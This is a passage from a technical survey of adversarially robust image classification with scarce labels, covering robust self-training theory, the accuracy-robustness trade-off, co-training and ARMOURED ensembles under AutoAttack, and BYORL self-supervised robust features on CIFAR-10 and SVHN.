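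The loss of clean accuracy depends on the robust curve being more complicated than the ordinary one. When Raghunathan and colleagues made the true curve flat, robust training lowered the clean error at every sample size, because it averaged out noise in the labels.

### The theorem on robust self-training

The 2020 paper extends the argument to linear prediction with more weights than labelled points. Many weight vectors then fit the labels exactly, and the learner picks the shortest one. A three-dimensional example shows how correct extra information can make the result worse.

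Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only labelled input is (0, 0, 1), whose value is 1. Its attacked copy is (1, 1, 0), which also has the true value 1. Fitting both inputs forces the first two weights to add up to 1, and the solution with the smallest norm sets each to 1/2. This moves the first weight closer to its true value of 1 and the second away from its true value of 0. If the input coordinates are uncorrelated, as the table assumes, the clean error is the sum of the squared weight errors, each multiplied by the average square of the matching coordinate. The table uses averages of 1 for the first coordinate and 9 for the second.

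| Training | Weights | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| With the attacked copy | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2.5 |
| Robust self-training | (0.9, 0.1, 1) | 0.1 |

The preference for short vectors does not account for mistakes in the second weight adding nine times as much error. Unlabelled inputs supply this information because they show how large each coordinate tends to be. In this setting, robust self-training is limited to weight vectors that fit the labels and give the same prediction before and after every allowed change to the input. Among these, it selects the one whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the teacher's in mean square.

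Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the student then satisfies

$$L_{\text{clean}}(\text{student}) \le L_{\text{clean}}(\text{teacher}), \qquad L_{\text{robust}}(\text{student}) = L_{\text{clean}}(\text{student})$$

The theorem assumes that:

- the true relation is linear and the labels have no noise;
- no allowed change alters the true value;
- the teacher fits every labelled point exactly;
- there are unlimited unlabelled inputs, so the learner knows the average squares and correlations of the coordinates;
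- the student meets the robustness constraints exactly, on all inputs.

The admissible weight vectors form a flat space that contains the true weights, and the student is the point in this space nearest to the teacher. By Pythagoras' theorem, the student is at least as close to the true weights as the teacher is. The clean error is the square of the distance to the true weights, so the student's clean error is no higher than the teacher's.

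The theorem compares the student with a teacher trained only on the labelled data, so it does not guarantee that the student will match an ordinary model that also learns from the unlabelled inputs.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Raghunathan and colleagues tested robust self-training with plain adversarial training as the robust loss, applied to equal parts of clean and attacked images. The models in the table were trained on all 50,000 labelled images, and the self-trained ones also used the 500,000 web images of Carmon and colleagues. The first two rows use a WRN-40-2 and a PGD attack with 40 steps and five restarts. The last row uses a WRN-28-10 and a PGD attack that the paper describes as 20-step in one place and as the 40-step version in another.

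| Budget | Ordinary, clean | Adversarial training, clean / robust | Robust self-training, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 94.6% | 94.2% / 85.6% | 95.6% / 88.7% |
| 2/255 | 94.6% | 92.7% / 77.9% | 95.2% / 83.5% |
| 8/255 | 95.2% | 87.3% / 45.8% | 91.8% / 58.5% |

At the two small budgets, the self-trained models are more accurate on clean images than the ordinary model, as the theorem would suggest. At the usual budget, self-training recovers 4.5 of the 7.9 points that adversarial training loses. However, the ordinary models in the table did not use the web images. Ordinary self-training with these images reaches 96.4% with the WRN-28-10, so the gap is 4.6 points when both models use them. The unlabelled images therefore reduce the loss of clean accuracy by about two fifths, and the paper does not settle whether enough of them would eliminate it.

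The gain in clean accuracy was about three times as large on small labelled subsets as on the full training set, which fits the staircase example. Self-training also helped where robust training does not lower clean accuracy. For rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts, a WRN-40-2 trained on the worst of ten random transformations reached 95.0% clean accuracy and 73.9% robust accuracy, measured by a grid search over rotations and shifts. Adding the unlabelled images raised the two accuracies to 95.8% and 75.1%.

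### A conflict that data cannot remove

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) describes a distribution on which robust training lowers clean accuracy even with infinite data. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 95%. There are also d weak features, each equal to ηy plus noise of standard deviation 1, where η is small. Each weak feature alone predicts the label poorly, but their average predicts it with over 99% accuracy once η is at least 3/√d.

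An attacker who can change each feature by 2η turns the mean of every weak feature from ηy into −ηy. The weak features then look exactly like those of the other class, while the strong feature, which is a whole unit from zero, barely changes. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier has a clean error of at most δ, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

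To do better than 95% on clean inputs, a classifier has to follow the weak features in cases where the strong one is wrong. But an attacked input whose strong feature is right looks just like a clean input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier has to give both inputs the same label, so it gets one of them wrong.

Unlabelled inputs cannot change this, because the bound holds even when the distribution is known exactly. The theorem on robust self-training does not apply because it requires that attacks never change the true value, and here an attack changes which class is more probable given the features.

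### Telling a shortage from a conflict

If adversarial training lowers clean accuracy only because there is too little data, the loss should disappear as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a WRN-40-2 on between 1,250 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 4/255, and the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as the set grew. Tsipras and colleagues saw the opposite trend with ℓ2 attacks. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, but reduced it when there were many.

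On MNIST, the disagreement seems to come from optimisation. Raghunathan and colleagues found that with a different initialisation, adversarial training lowered the clean error instead of raising it. On CIFAR-10, the two groups may have seen different parts of the same curve of the gap against training set size, since Raghunathan and colleagues also noticed a slight benefit from adversarial training with only about 100 images. Min, Chen and Karbasi proved in 2020 that under weak attacks the gap can widen with more data and then close, while under attacks strong enough to change the true class it never closes. The CIFAR-10 training set is too small to show whether the gap eventually closes.

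Another test is to measure how far apart the classes are. If images of different classes always differ by at least 2r, a classifier can assign each input to the class with the nearest image. A change smaller than r then never alters its answer, so it is perfectly accurate and robust. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that the largest pixel difference between the closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes is 0.212, far more than twice the usual budget of 0.031. On SVHN the figure is 0.094, with three duplicate or very noisy images excluded. They conclude that the trade-off is not inherent and blame current training methods. In their experiments, adversarially trained networks had 99.8% clean accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and 83.5% on test images. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that randomly switches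 off parts of the network, narrowed such gaps.

This evidence is weak, because a sample from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, two random points differ by more than 1 in thousands of features, while the attacker needs to change each feature by only 0.06. Points in a sample can therefore be far apart even though the classes overlap. The measurement shows that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on the available images, but it cannot rule out a conflict for images in general. The best argument against an intrinsic conflict is still human vision, which small pixel changes do not fool. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks also use fragile features that people ignore.

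Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, it may be infeasible to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of distributions for which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a linear one is always perfectly accurate. The label is the sign of a single coordinate, which makes it easy to learn but also easy to attack. The robust rule can be any function of the other d − 1 binary coordinates, so there are 2^(d−1) separate values to learn. More data would solve this in principle, but no realistic number of inputs, labelled or not, would be enough.

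Published models do not settle whether robust models lose clean accuracy because of a shortage of data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class, the gap was 17.5 points. A shortage of data would produce this pattern, but so would classes that lie closer together. The average clean accuracy of new CIFAR-10 entries rose from 87.1% in 2018 to 91.4% in 2024. The most robust entry, a WRN-94-16, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the best ordinary model has 99.5% clean accuracy.

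### Weaker attacks for some images

Some methods try to improve the balance by changing the attacked images used in training. Ye, Kannan and Prasanna (2024), in *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation*, do this with few labels and many unlabelled images. A FixMatch teacher first gives each unlabelled image a soft pseudo-label. Training then runs PGD on every image as usual, but also looks for a weaker version of each attack, on the straight line between the clean and the attacked image:

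$$x(\alpha) = \alpha\,x_{\text{PGD}} + (1-\alpha)\,x$$

The margin at x(α) is the score of the model's top class minus the score of the true class. For an unlabelled image, an average of the class scores, weighted by the pseudo-label, replaces the true-class score. A binary search finds the largest α that keeps the margin below a threshold ρ, so the image crosses the decision boundary only slightly. The search needs a few more forward passes but no second attack.

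For example, suppose the true class is class 1 and the attack moves the scores from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). If the scores change evenly along the line, a threshold of 0.1 gives α = 0.75, which reduces an input change of 8/255 to 6/255. If the full attack does not exceed the threshold, the search leaves it essentially unchanged.

The loss is the robust self-training loss, with the stability term split between the full and the weakened attack. The budget rises from zero to 10/255 by epoch 70, then returns to 8/255.

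The table gives clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy at ε = 8/255. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have 4,000 labels each, and SVHN has 1,000. The rest of each training set is unlabelled. The networks are a WRN-28-5 for CIFAR-10, a WRN-28-8 for CIFAR-100 and a WRN-28-2 for SVHN. "Weighted" refers to the adaptively weighted loss of Yang, Kong and Kim.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
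| FixMatch, not robust | 95.1% / 0% | 59.7% / 0% | 97.4% / 0% |
| UAT++ | 84.5% / 49.3% | 51.7% / 25.8% | 90.4% / 45.4% |
| RST | 82.7% / 50.7% | 50.6% / 26.2% | 91.1% / 49.1% |
| RST with interpolation | 83.3% / 51.2% | 50.7% / 26.4% | 91.4% / 49.8% |
| Weighted RST | 84.2% / 51.7% | 53.5% / 25.1% | 91.0% / 45.0% |
| Weighted RST with interpolation | 84.6% / 52.0% | 54.0% / 25.8% | 93.7% / 53.2% |

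Interpolation and the varying budget together improve both figures in every case, usually by less than a point. The large gain on SVHN is less certain, because results from the weighted method without interpolation varied widely between runs. On CIFAR-10, a schedule that raised the budget to 8/255 and held it there gave higher clean accuracy (83.9%) but lower AutoAttack accuracy (50.5%).

All the CIFAR-10 students are at least 10 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the FixMatch model. About 95% of the FixMatch model's labels should be right, so wrong labels can explain only a small part of this gap. Most of it must come from robust training itself, on a set of only 50,000 images.

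### Recent attempts to align the two accuracies

Wang and colleagues also weaken some attacks, but without adding unlabelled data. They first examined training images so close to the decision boundary that a change of 0.8/255 fools the network. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, weakening the attacks on these images hardly affected robustness, and a suitable reduction raised clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on the other images removed much of the robustness. Their method therefore attacks images near the boundary with a small, fixed budget.

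It also adds a consistency regulariser. Training alters each image in two random ways, attacks both versions and blends the two attacked images. The prediction on the blend has to match the same blend of the predictions on the two clean versions. This lets the model's output shift gradually as an image changes, as long as the top class stays the same.

With 50,000 labels and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the method improved on plain adversarial training, raising the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 82.9% to 83.7% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 46.7% to 47.9%. With a WRN-28-10, clean accuracy stayed at 87.5% and AutoAttack accuracy rose from 51.0% to 51.8%. When added to a stronger recipe on a PreActResNet-18, the method reached 82.8% clean accuracy and 51.7% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 82.3% and 50.8% for RPAT, a competing method from 2025. These gains are much smaller than those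 from 500,000 unlabelled images.

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains one model on a mixture of clean images and attacks of several strengths. The share of clean images controls the balance between clean accuracy and robustness, and does not depend on unlabelled data. Doubling the weight on clean images raised a WRN-28-10's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.2% to 94.6% but lowered its accuracy under attack at 8/255 by 1.6 points. With a ResNet-18, both accuracies rose slightly.

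Unlabelled inputs are essential in the setting of *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (2025), where labels come from one domain and the model has to work in another. Adding adversarial training directly to the transfer between domains greatly reduces clean accuracy in the new domain. The paper attributes this to interference between the two kinds of training, which its method, DART, is designed to suppress. DART lost less than one point of clean accuracy, and in some tests its accuracy under attack matched its clean accuracy. Such a small gap between the two accuracies is rare among robust image classifiers, so checking for gradient masking is especially important here.

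## Several networks that label for each other: co-training and ARMOURED

When labels are scarce, a teacher network makes many mistakes and cannot detect them. If it is confidently wrong about an image, it will probably give the same wrong label the next time. A second network can expose these mistakes if it makes different ones. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?*, use a pair of networks this way to produce pseudo-labels for a separate robust student. Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *ARMOURED*, also make the differences between networks part of the defence, hoping that an attack on one network will fail against the others.

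### Labels from agreement

The idea comes from co-training, which Blum and Mitchell introduced in 1998. In one of their examples, two models classify web pages. One uses the text of a page, and the other uses only the words of the links that point to it. When one model is confident about an unlabelled page, that page goes into the other model's training set with the predicted label. A page with confusing text may have clear links, so each model can correct some of the other's mistakes.

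This is multi-view learning, because each model has its own view of the same input. Images are harder to split into two views. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) distinguishes multi-view learning, which represents each input in several ways, from multi-model learning, which uses several models. Robust co-training is closer to multi-model learning, since both networks receive the same pixels and any difference between them must come from training.

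The accuracy of the shared labels depends heavily on that difference. Suppose there are ten classes and two networks each classify 80% of images correctly. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes, both are right on 64% of images and both choose the same wrong class on only 0.4%. When they agree, they are right about 99% of the time, but they disagree on more than a third of the images. If the networks have half their mistakes in common, their accuracy when they agree drops to about 88%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they always agree and their shared labels are only 80% accurate, the same as one network's.

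### Does label accuracy limit robustness?

Zhang, Han and colleagues first tested whether better pseudo-labels would help. They kept 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, treated the other 46,000 training images as unlabelled, and adversarially trained a ResNet-10 while varying the number of unlabelled images and the accuracy of their pseudo-labels. For a given number of unlabelled images, more accurate labels raised clean accuracy and robust accuracy under 5-step and 10-step PGD. This held for both plain adversarial training and TRADES. Adding images helped when their labels were accurate and did harm otherwise. The researchers concluded that pseudo-label quality is the bottleneck.

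Uesato and colleagues, by contrast, had found that robust accuracy hardly changed until more than 23% of the pseudo-labels were wrong. The amount of pseudo-labelled data may explain part of the difference. Uesato and colleagues used four pseudo-labels for every true label, while Zhang, Han and colleagues used up to eleven and a half, so wrong labels could make up more of their training set. The weight on the stability term in TRADES may also matter. Zhang, Han and colleagues set it to 1, compared with 6 in robust self-training. The pseudo-label affects only the class term, so a low weight on stability gives wrong labels more influence.

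### Robust co-training

The teacher in RST learns only from labelled images, so it can't use the unlabelled ones to locate the gaps between classes, and its labels don't improve as more unlabelled images are added. The simplest remedy is to have the teacher label the unlabelled images repeatedly, adding its confident predictions to its training set each time. Zhang, Han and colleagues found that this gave clearly better labels than RST's single pass, but the network also memorised its early mistakes.

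They then trained two networks together. Each network saw the labelled images in its own random order, and a penalty on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their predictions on unlabelled images encouraged them to agree. This improved the labels further, but the penalty gradually removed the differences that made the second network useful. After about 350 epochs, the two networks gave nearly identical predictions. With 30,000 unlabelled images, the pair labelled about as accurately as a single self-trained network.

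Something therefore has to keep the networks apart. They cannot differ much on the training images, as *Deep Co-Training for Semi-Supervised Image Segmentation* (2019) explains, because the true labels constrain them on labelled images and they have to agree on unlabelled ones. Qiao and colleagues had solved this problem in 2018 by letting the networks differ on adversarial examples. Zhang, Han and colleagues adopt their idea with the penalty

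$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(f_1(x),\, f_2(x'_1)\big) + D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(f_2(x),\, f_1(x'_2)\big)$$

where f₁ and f₂ are the two networks' predictions, x′₁ is a copy of x attacked against network 1, and x′₂ is a copy attacked against network 2. On an image that fools network 1, network 2 should still give the answer that network 1 gave before the attack. Two identical networks would fail this test whenever the attack worked, because the same image would fool both. The penalty does not force the networks apart if both resist the attack, so it promotes diversity only while they remain easy to fool.

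The full procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a batch of unlabelled images for both networks and a separate batch of labelled images for each.
2. Attack each network with a single FGSM step at a budget of 0.02. The attack uses the true label on labelled images and the network's own prediction on unlabelled ones.
3. Update each network with the ordinary loss on its labelled batch, ten times the divergence between the two networks on clean unlabelled images, and half the diversity penalty on labelled and unlabelled images.
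4. After 600 epochs, pick one of the two networks at random and use it to label all the unlabelled images.
5. Train a new network on all the images, with plain adversarial training or TRADES.

With the diversity penalty, the two networks still gave different predictions late in training. Their labels were also much more accurate than those of RST's teacher, as the next table shows. All the labelling networks had the same small convolutional architecture.

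| Source of pseudo-labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| RST teacher | about 73% correct | about 82% correct |
| Co-trained pair | 80–90% correct | 89–92% correct |

The ranges reflect the number of unlabelled images, from 4,000 to 46,000 on CIFAR-10 and from 1,000 to 72,000 on SVHN. As this number grew, the co-trained pair became more accurate, while RST's teacher did not improve and sometimes became slightly less accurate.

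Students trained on the better labels had higher clean and robust accuracy than RST students in all four settings that Zhang, Han and colleagues tried, three on CIFAR-10 and one on SVHN. They published these gains only as curves, so there are no exact figures to compare with other methods. They attacked the students with 5-step and 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031, with a step size of 0.003. The 5-step attack is a very weak test because it can move a pixel by at most 0.015 from its starting point, less than half of ε.

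Their experiments include no stronger attack, but there is little reason to suspect gradient masking, because the final student is a single network with a standard robust loss and the two co-trained networks affect only its labels. The choice of baseline is a bigger concern. Yang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-5 in the ordinary way on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and no unlabelled ones, and it reached 81.8% clean accuracy, which is already within the range of the co-trained pair. The same architecture reached about 96% when they trained it with FixMatch, which also uses the unlabelled images but needs only one network.

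### Diversity as a defence

ARMOURED trains several networks at once and uses agreement among them to select pseudo-labels. Two further loss terms make the networks' predictions more diverse. The basic version skips the most computationally intensive part of adversarial training, generating adversarial examples, but a stronger version includes it.

An adversarial example for one network often fools others trained on the same task, especially if they are similar. Averaging the predictions of similar networks therefore gives little protection, which is the argument for making them diverse. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, proposed making the networks agree on the right class but differ in how they rank the wrong ones. This ranking matters because, as Tack and colleagues later found, a successful attack usually makes a network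 predict the class it had ranked second.

Suppose the classes are dog, cat and horse, in that order, and the image shows a dog. Network 1 predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and network 2 predicts (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), so their second most likely classes differ. An attack on network 1 changes its prediction to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). If network 2 is unaffected, the average is (0.45, 0.35, 0.2) and the combined prediction is still "dog". If both networks had initially predicted (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the attack had changed both predictions to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the average would also be (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and the attack would have succeeded.

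### The determinant and the entropy

ARMOURED's two diversity terms draw on determinantal point processes and entropy maximisation. Pang and colleagues had already combined these ideas in a defence for fully labelled data, and their formulas show how the terms work.

A determinantal point process chooses a subset of items at random, favouring diverse subsets (Gong, Chao and colleagues, 2014, *Large-Margin Determinantal Point Processes*). The probability of a subset depends on the determinant of a matrix of similarities between its items. Two nearly identical items make the determinant almost zero, so the process rarely chooses them together.

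Pang and colleagues apply the determinant to networks instead of items. For each network they remove the probability of the true class, and scale the remaining list of probabilities to length 1. With these lists as the columns of a matrix M, the diversity is

$$\det\big(M^\top M\big)$$

which is the square of the volume that the lists span. For two networks it equals 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. In the example, the lists before scaling are (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3). Each has length √0.1, so

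$$c = \frac{0.3\times0.1 + 0.1\times0.3}{0.1} = 0.6, \qquad 1 - c^2 = 0.64$$

The entropy term measures how evenly the average prediction p̄ spreads over the classes:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_c \bar p_c \ln \bar p_c$$

Training rewards high entropy and a large logarithm of the determinant. The table gives the determinant and the entropy for three pairs of networks, where every network assigns a probability of 0.6 to the true class.

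| Network 1 | Network 2 | Determinant | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0 | 0.90 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| (0.6, 0.4, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0.4) | 1 | 0.95 |

The last two pairs have the same average and therefore the same entropy, but the determinant is larger for the pair whose wrong classes do not overlap. The determinant is not enough on its own, because it depends only on the angles between the lists, so the ordinary loss can still push the total probability of the wrong classes towards zero. Pang and colleagues proved that, without the entropy term, the best solution is for every network to give the true class a probability of 1, as it would be with no diversity term. With both terms and three networks on CIFAR-10, each network ideally splits its remaining probability equally among three of the nine wrong classes,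 with no overlap between networks.

The determinant leaves out the true class, so calculating it requires a label or pseudo-label. Yang and colleagues list both of ARMOURED's diversity terms as functions of the label or pseudo-label. If the pseudo-label were wrong, a determinant of this kind would treat the true class as one of the wrong ones and reward the networks for disagreeing about it, so diversity also depends on accurate pseudo-labels.

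### Early evidence for diversity

Pang and colleagues tested their terms on the averaged output of three ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50,000 labels. The table gives robust accuracy under 10-step PGD at two small budgets, the larger of which is about 5/255.

| Training | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity terms | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| Entropy only | 43.2% | 26.8% |
| Entropy and determinant | 48.4% | 30.4% |

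The individual networks made slightly more mistakes on clean images, but the ensemble's clean error fell from 6.78% to 6.56%. Attacks on one network also fooled the others less often, as the theory predicted.

At ε = 0.02, the entropy term provided 20 of the 24 points gained. Pang and colleagues noted that it also makes the networks more diverse, even without the determinant. But it makes their average prediction less confident, and attacks that rely on cross-entropy are sensitive to confidence. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which has no fixed budget and works on the raw class scores, entropy alone raised CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 18.8% to 19.2% at the attack's strongest setting, while both terms together raised it to 25.6%. When the networks were also adversarially trained with PGD, the two terms together added only 3.4 points at ε = 0.02, from 32.8% to 36.2%.

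A more basic limit of the transfer argument is that an attacker who knows all the networks does not need an attack on one to transfer to the rest. The attacker can run PGD on the average prediction to look for a single input change that shifts all the networks' predictions at once. Such a change may exist even when attacks on individual networks transfer poorly.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated Pang and colleagues' defence, along with twelve other published defences, using adaptive attacks, which they designed for each defence. The original evaluations had also attempted adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues found that such evaluations are typically incomplete. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* shows that the usual PGD attacks overstate the robustness of ensembles that choose among their networks at random, and describes an adaptive attack that defeats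 these ensembles too.

### ARMOURED under AutoAttack

Yang and colleagues compared ARMOURED with their own method, SRST-AWR, which trains a single robust student with a FixMatch teacher. The next table gives their results, using the version of ARMOURED with adversarial training. Both methods use the WRN-28-2 architecture, with 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on SVHN. The perturbation limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN, and the numbers after ± show the variation between runs.

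| Dataset and method | Clean | 7-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ARMOURED | 76.76 ± 1.60% | 55.12 ± 4.90% | 35.24 ± 4.56% |
| CIFAR-10, SRST-AWR | 81.78 ± 0.03% | 52.43 ± 0.10% | 47.41 ± 0.11% |
| SVHN, ARMOURED | 92.44 ± 0.64% | 62.10 ± 8.39% | 23.35 ± 3.22% |
| SVHN, SRST-AWR | 95.30 ± 0.05% | 81.19 ± 0.03% | 78.21 ± 0.03% |

On CIFAR-10, ARMOURED is ahead of SRST-AWR by 2.7 points under 7-step PGD, which is less than the variation between ARMOURED's runs, and behind by 12.2 points under AutoAttack. On SVHN, it is behind by 19 points under PGD and 55 under AutoAttack. When the attack changes from PGD to AutoAttack, SRST-AWR's accuracy falls by 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on SVHN, while ARMOURED's falls by 20 and 39. Some drop is normal because 7-step PGD is a weak attack, but ARMOURED's drops are abnormally large.

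Yang and colleagues did not run ARMOURED because they had no official code for it. They matched its architecture and budgets and quoted all its figures, including those for AutoAttack, from the original paper. The comparison is therefore between two sets of training and testing procedures. They also report choosing their best checkpoint by its accuracy under 10-step PGD on the test set, which slightly favours SRST-AWR. That advantage could hardly explain a lead of 12 points, let alone 55, and it does not affect the drop between the two ARMOURED figures.

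They attribute this drop mainly to gradient masking, where gradients mislead the attack without making the model robust. They note that AutoAttack is better at exposing masking because it includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and a version of PGD with a different loss. This explanation is plausible, and diversity may even cause the masking, because if the networks' gradients point in different directions, they partly cancel in the average and a short attack makes little progress. But the combined AutoAttack figure does not show which of the four attacks succeeded. If Square Attack had broken many images that PGD could not, this would be direct evidence of masking. A longer PGD attack with a better loss might also have closed much of the gap, in which case the 7-step test was too weak.

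In the conference abstract of *ARMOURED*, Lu and colleagues claim that the method is robust against "strong adaptive adversaries" under small perturbation budgets. They also claim that, with adversarial training added, it outperforms the leading robust methods on CIFAR-10 and gets competitive results on SVHN. In another version of the abstract, they claim gains only under PGD attacks and do not mention adaptive ones.

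The AutoAttack results do not strictly contradict the claim about small budgets, because they are for larger budgets and for the version with adversarial training. But ARMOURED fell to 23.35% on SVHN, where the budget was only half the usual one for CIFAR-10. Any budget at which it is robust on SVHN is probably even smaller. AutoAttack is also a fixed set of attacks that nobody adapted to ARMOURED, and an attack designed for its combination of networks could lower the figures further.

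Later work on scarce labels has concentrated on single student networks. Ye and colleagues compared their method with UAT++, RST and SRST-AWR, but not with ARMOURED. Research has also turned to choosing training images. In *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025), Ghosh, Xu and Zhang aim to reduce the number of unlabelled or generated images that robust training needs.

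## Learning robust features before using any labels

The co-trained pair labelled images better than RST's teacher because it also learned from the unlabelled ones. One can go further and train a robust network on images alone, using labels only at the end to attach class names to the features it has learned. Gowal, Huang and colleagues proposed such a method in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime* (2021), after finding that pseudo-labelling breaks down when labels are very scarce.

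### Pseudo-labelling with 500 labels

Uesato and colleagues proved that in the two-cloud model, a single label is enough for robustness if there are enough unlabelled points. Gowal and colleagues object that this does not hold in practice. They trained UAT-FT, the version with fixed pseudo-labels, on CIFAR-10 with between 1% and 100% of the labels.

Robust accuracy fell steeply as the number of labels decreased. The paper shows this decline only as curves, but it reports that the new method was up to twice as accurate under attack with the fewest labels. With 500 labels, the new method matched or beat UAT-FT with 5,000 to 10,000 labels.

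The theorem and the experiment are compatible, because the theorem assumes so little noise that one label is enough to train a teacher to over 99% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Uesato and colleagues' student trained successfully with a poor teacher, but it also had 4,000 true labels, whereas Gowal and colleagues' student had only the same 500 as its teacher. The experiment therefore shows that a teacher trained on 500 images is too weak, but not whether pseudo-labels from a semi-supervised teacher would also fail.

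### How BYORL works

The new method, Bootstrap Your Own Robust Latents (BYORL), adds an adversarial attack to BYOL, which *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub et al., 2020) introduced for ordinary image recognition. Both methods are self-supervised, meaning that the training task comes from the images themselves. One network is given an altered version of an image and learns to predict what a second network outputs for another altered version.

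The network in training, called the online network, has weights θ and three parts. An encoder turns the image into a list of features, a projector condenses the features into a shorter list, and a predictor guesses the other network's output from that list. The other network, called the target network, has its own weights ξ and consists of an encoder and a projector only. One training step goes as follows:

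1. Make two views of an image, v and v′, by random cropping, flipping and recolouring.
2. Pass v′ through the target network to get its output γ(v′).
3. Run 40 steps of PGD from a random point near v to find the allowed change δ that makes the online network's output κ(v + δ) least similar to γ(v′).
4. Compute the loss on the attacked view, then swap the two views, attack v′ instead and add the second loss.
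5. Update θ to reduce the total.
6. Move the target network slightly towards the online one, with ξ ← τξ + (1 − τ)θ.

The loss for one ordering of the views is

$$L(\theta) = 2 - 2\min_{\delta\in S}\; \frac{\langle \kappa_\theta(v+\delta),\, \gamma_\xi(v')\rangle}{\|\kappa_\theta(v+\delta)\|\,\|\gamma_\xi(v')\|}$$

where S is the set of allowed changes and the fraction is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the two outputs point in the same direction. If the similarity is 0.9 on the clean view and an attack lowers it to 0.3, the loss rises from 0.2 to 1.4. UAT-OT also used a moving target without labels, but its target was a list of class probabilities from the current network. BYORL's target is a list of features, and it comes from a different view and an averaged network.

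The decay rate τ starts at 0.996 and rises to 1. At first, the target network is roughly an average of the online network over its last 250 updates, or about two and a half passes through CIFAR-10 at the batch size of 512. As τ approaches 1, the target network almost stops changing.

After training, only the online encoder is kept. Its weights are frozen, and a linear classifier, which computes one weighted sum of the encoder's features per class, is trained on the labelled images. With 500 labels, the few labelled images are used only to set the classifier's weights.

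### Why the outputs do not become constant

As with UAT-OT, a network that gives the same output for every image would have zero loss, but BYOL avoids this solution in practice. Grill and colleagues suggest that this is because the target network moves only towards the online network, not in the direction that reduces the loss, so the two networks together do not descend towards the constant solution.

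Their further argument assumes that the predictor always makes the best possible guess. The average squared error is then the variance that remains in the target's output once the online output is known. Suppose the target outputs +1 for half the images and −1 for the rest. If the online output is constant, it gives no information about the target's sign, so the best guess is 0 and the error is 1. If the online output has the right sign for 90% of images, the best guesses are +0.8 and −0.8, and the error falls to 0.36. Training therefore encourages the online network to keep information about the image, and the target network slowly acquires that information. On this account, the target's slow updates matter because a sudden change would make the predictor's guesses poor.

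This is a hypothesis, and later work disputes part of it. BYOL without the averaged network had reached only 0.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, which seemed to show that averaging prevents the collapse. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (2020) found that the stop-gradient is the essential ingredient. Earlier experiments had not separated the two effects because an averaged target always includes a stop-gradient. Averaging can still improve accuracy, but it is not enough by itself to prevent collapse. Grill and colleagues found that a similar method with an averaged teacher but no predictor collapsed once they removed its classification loss.

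Gowal and colleagues also considered passing both the clean and the attacked view through the online network and rewarding agreement between the two outputs, in addition to agreement with the target. This raised the risk of collapse, because the network being trained produces both outputs and can make them agree by discarding whatever distinguishes one image from another.

### Results against ℓ2 attacks

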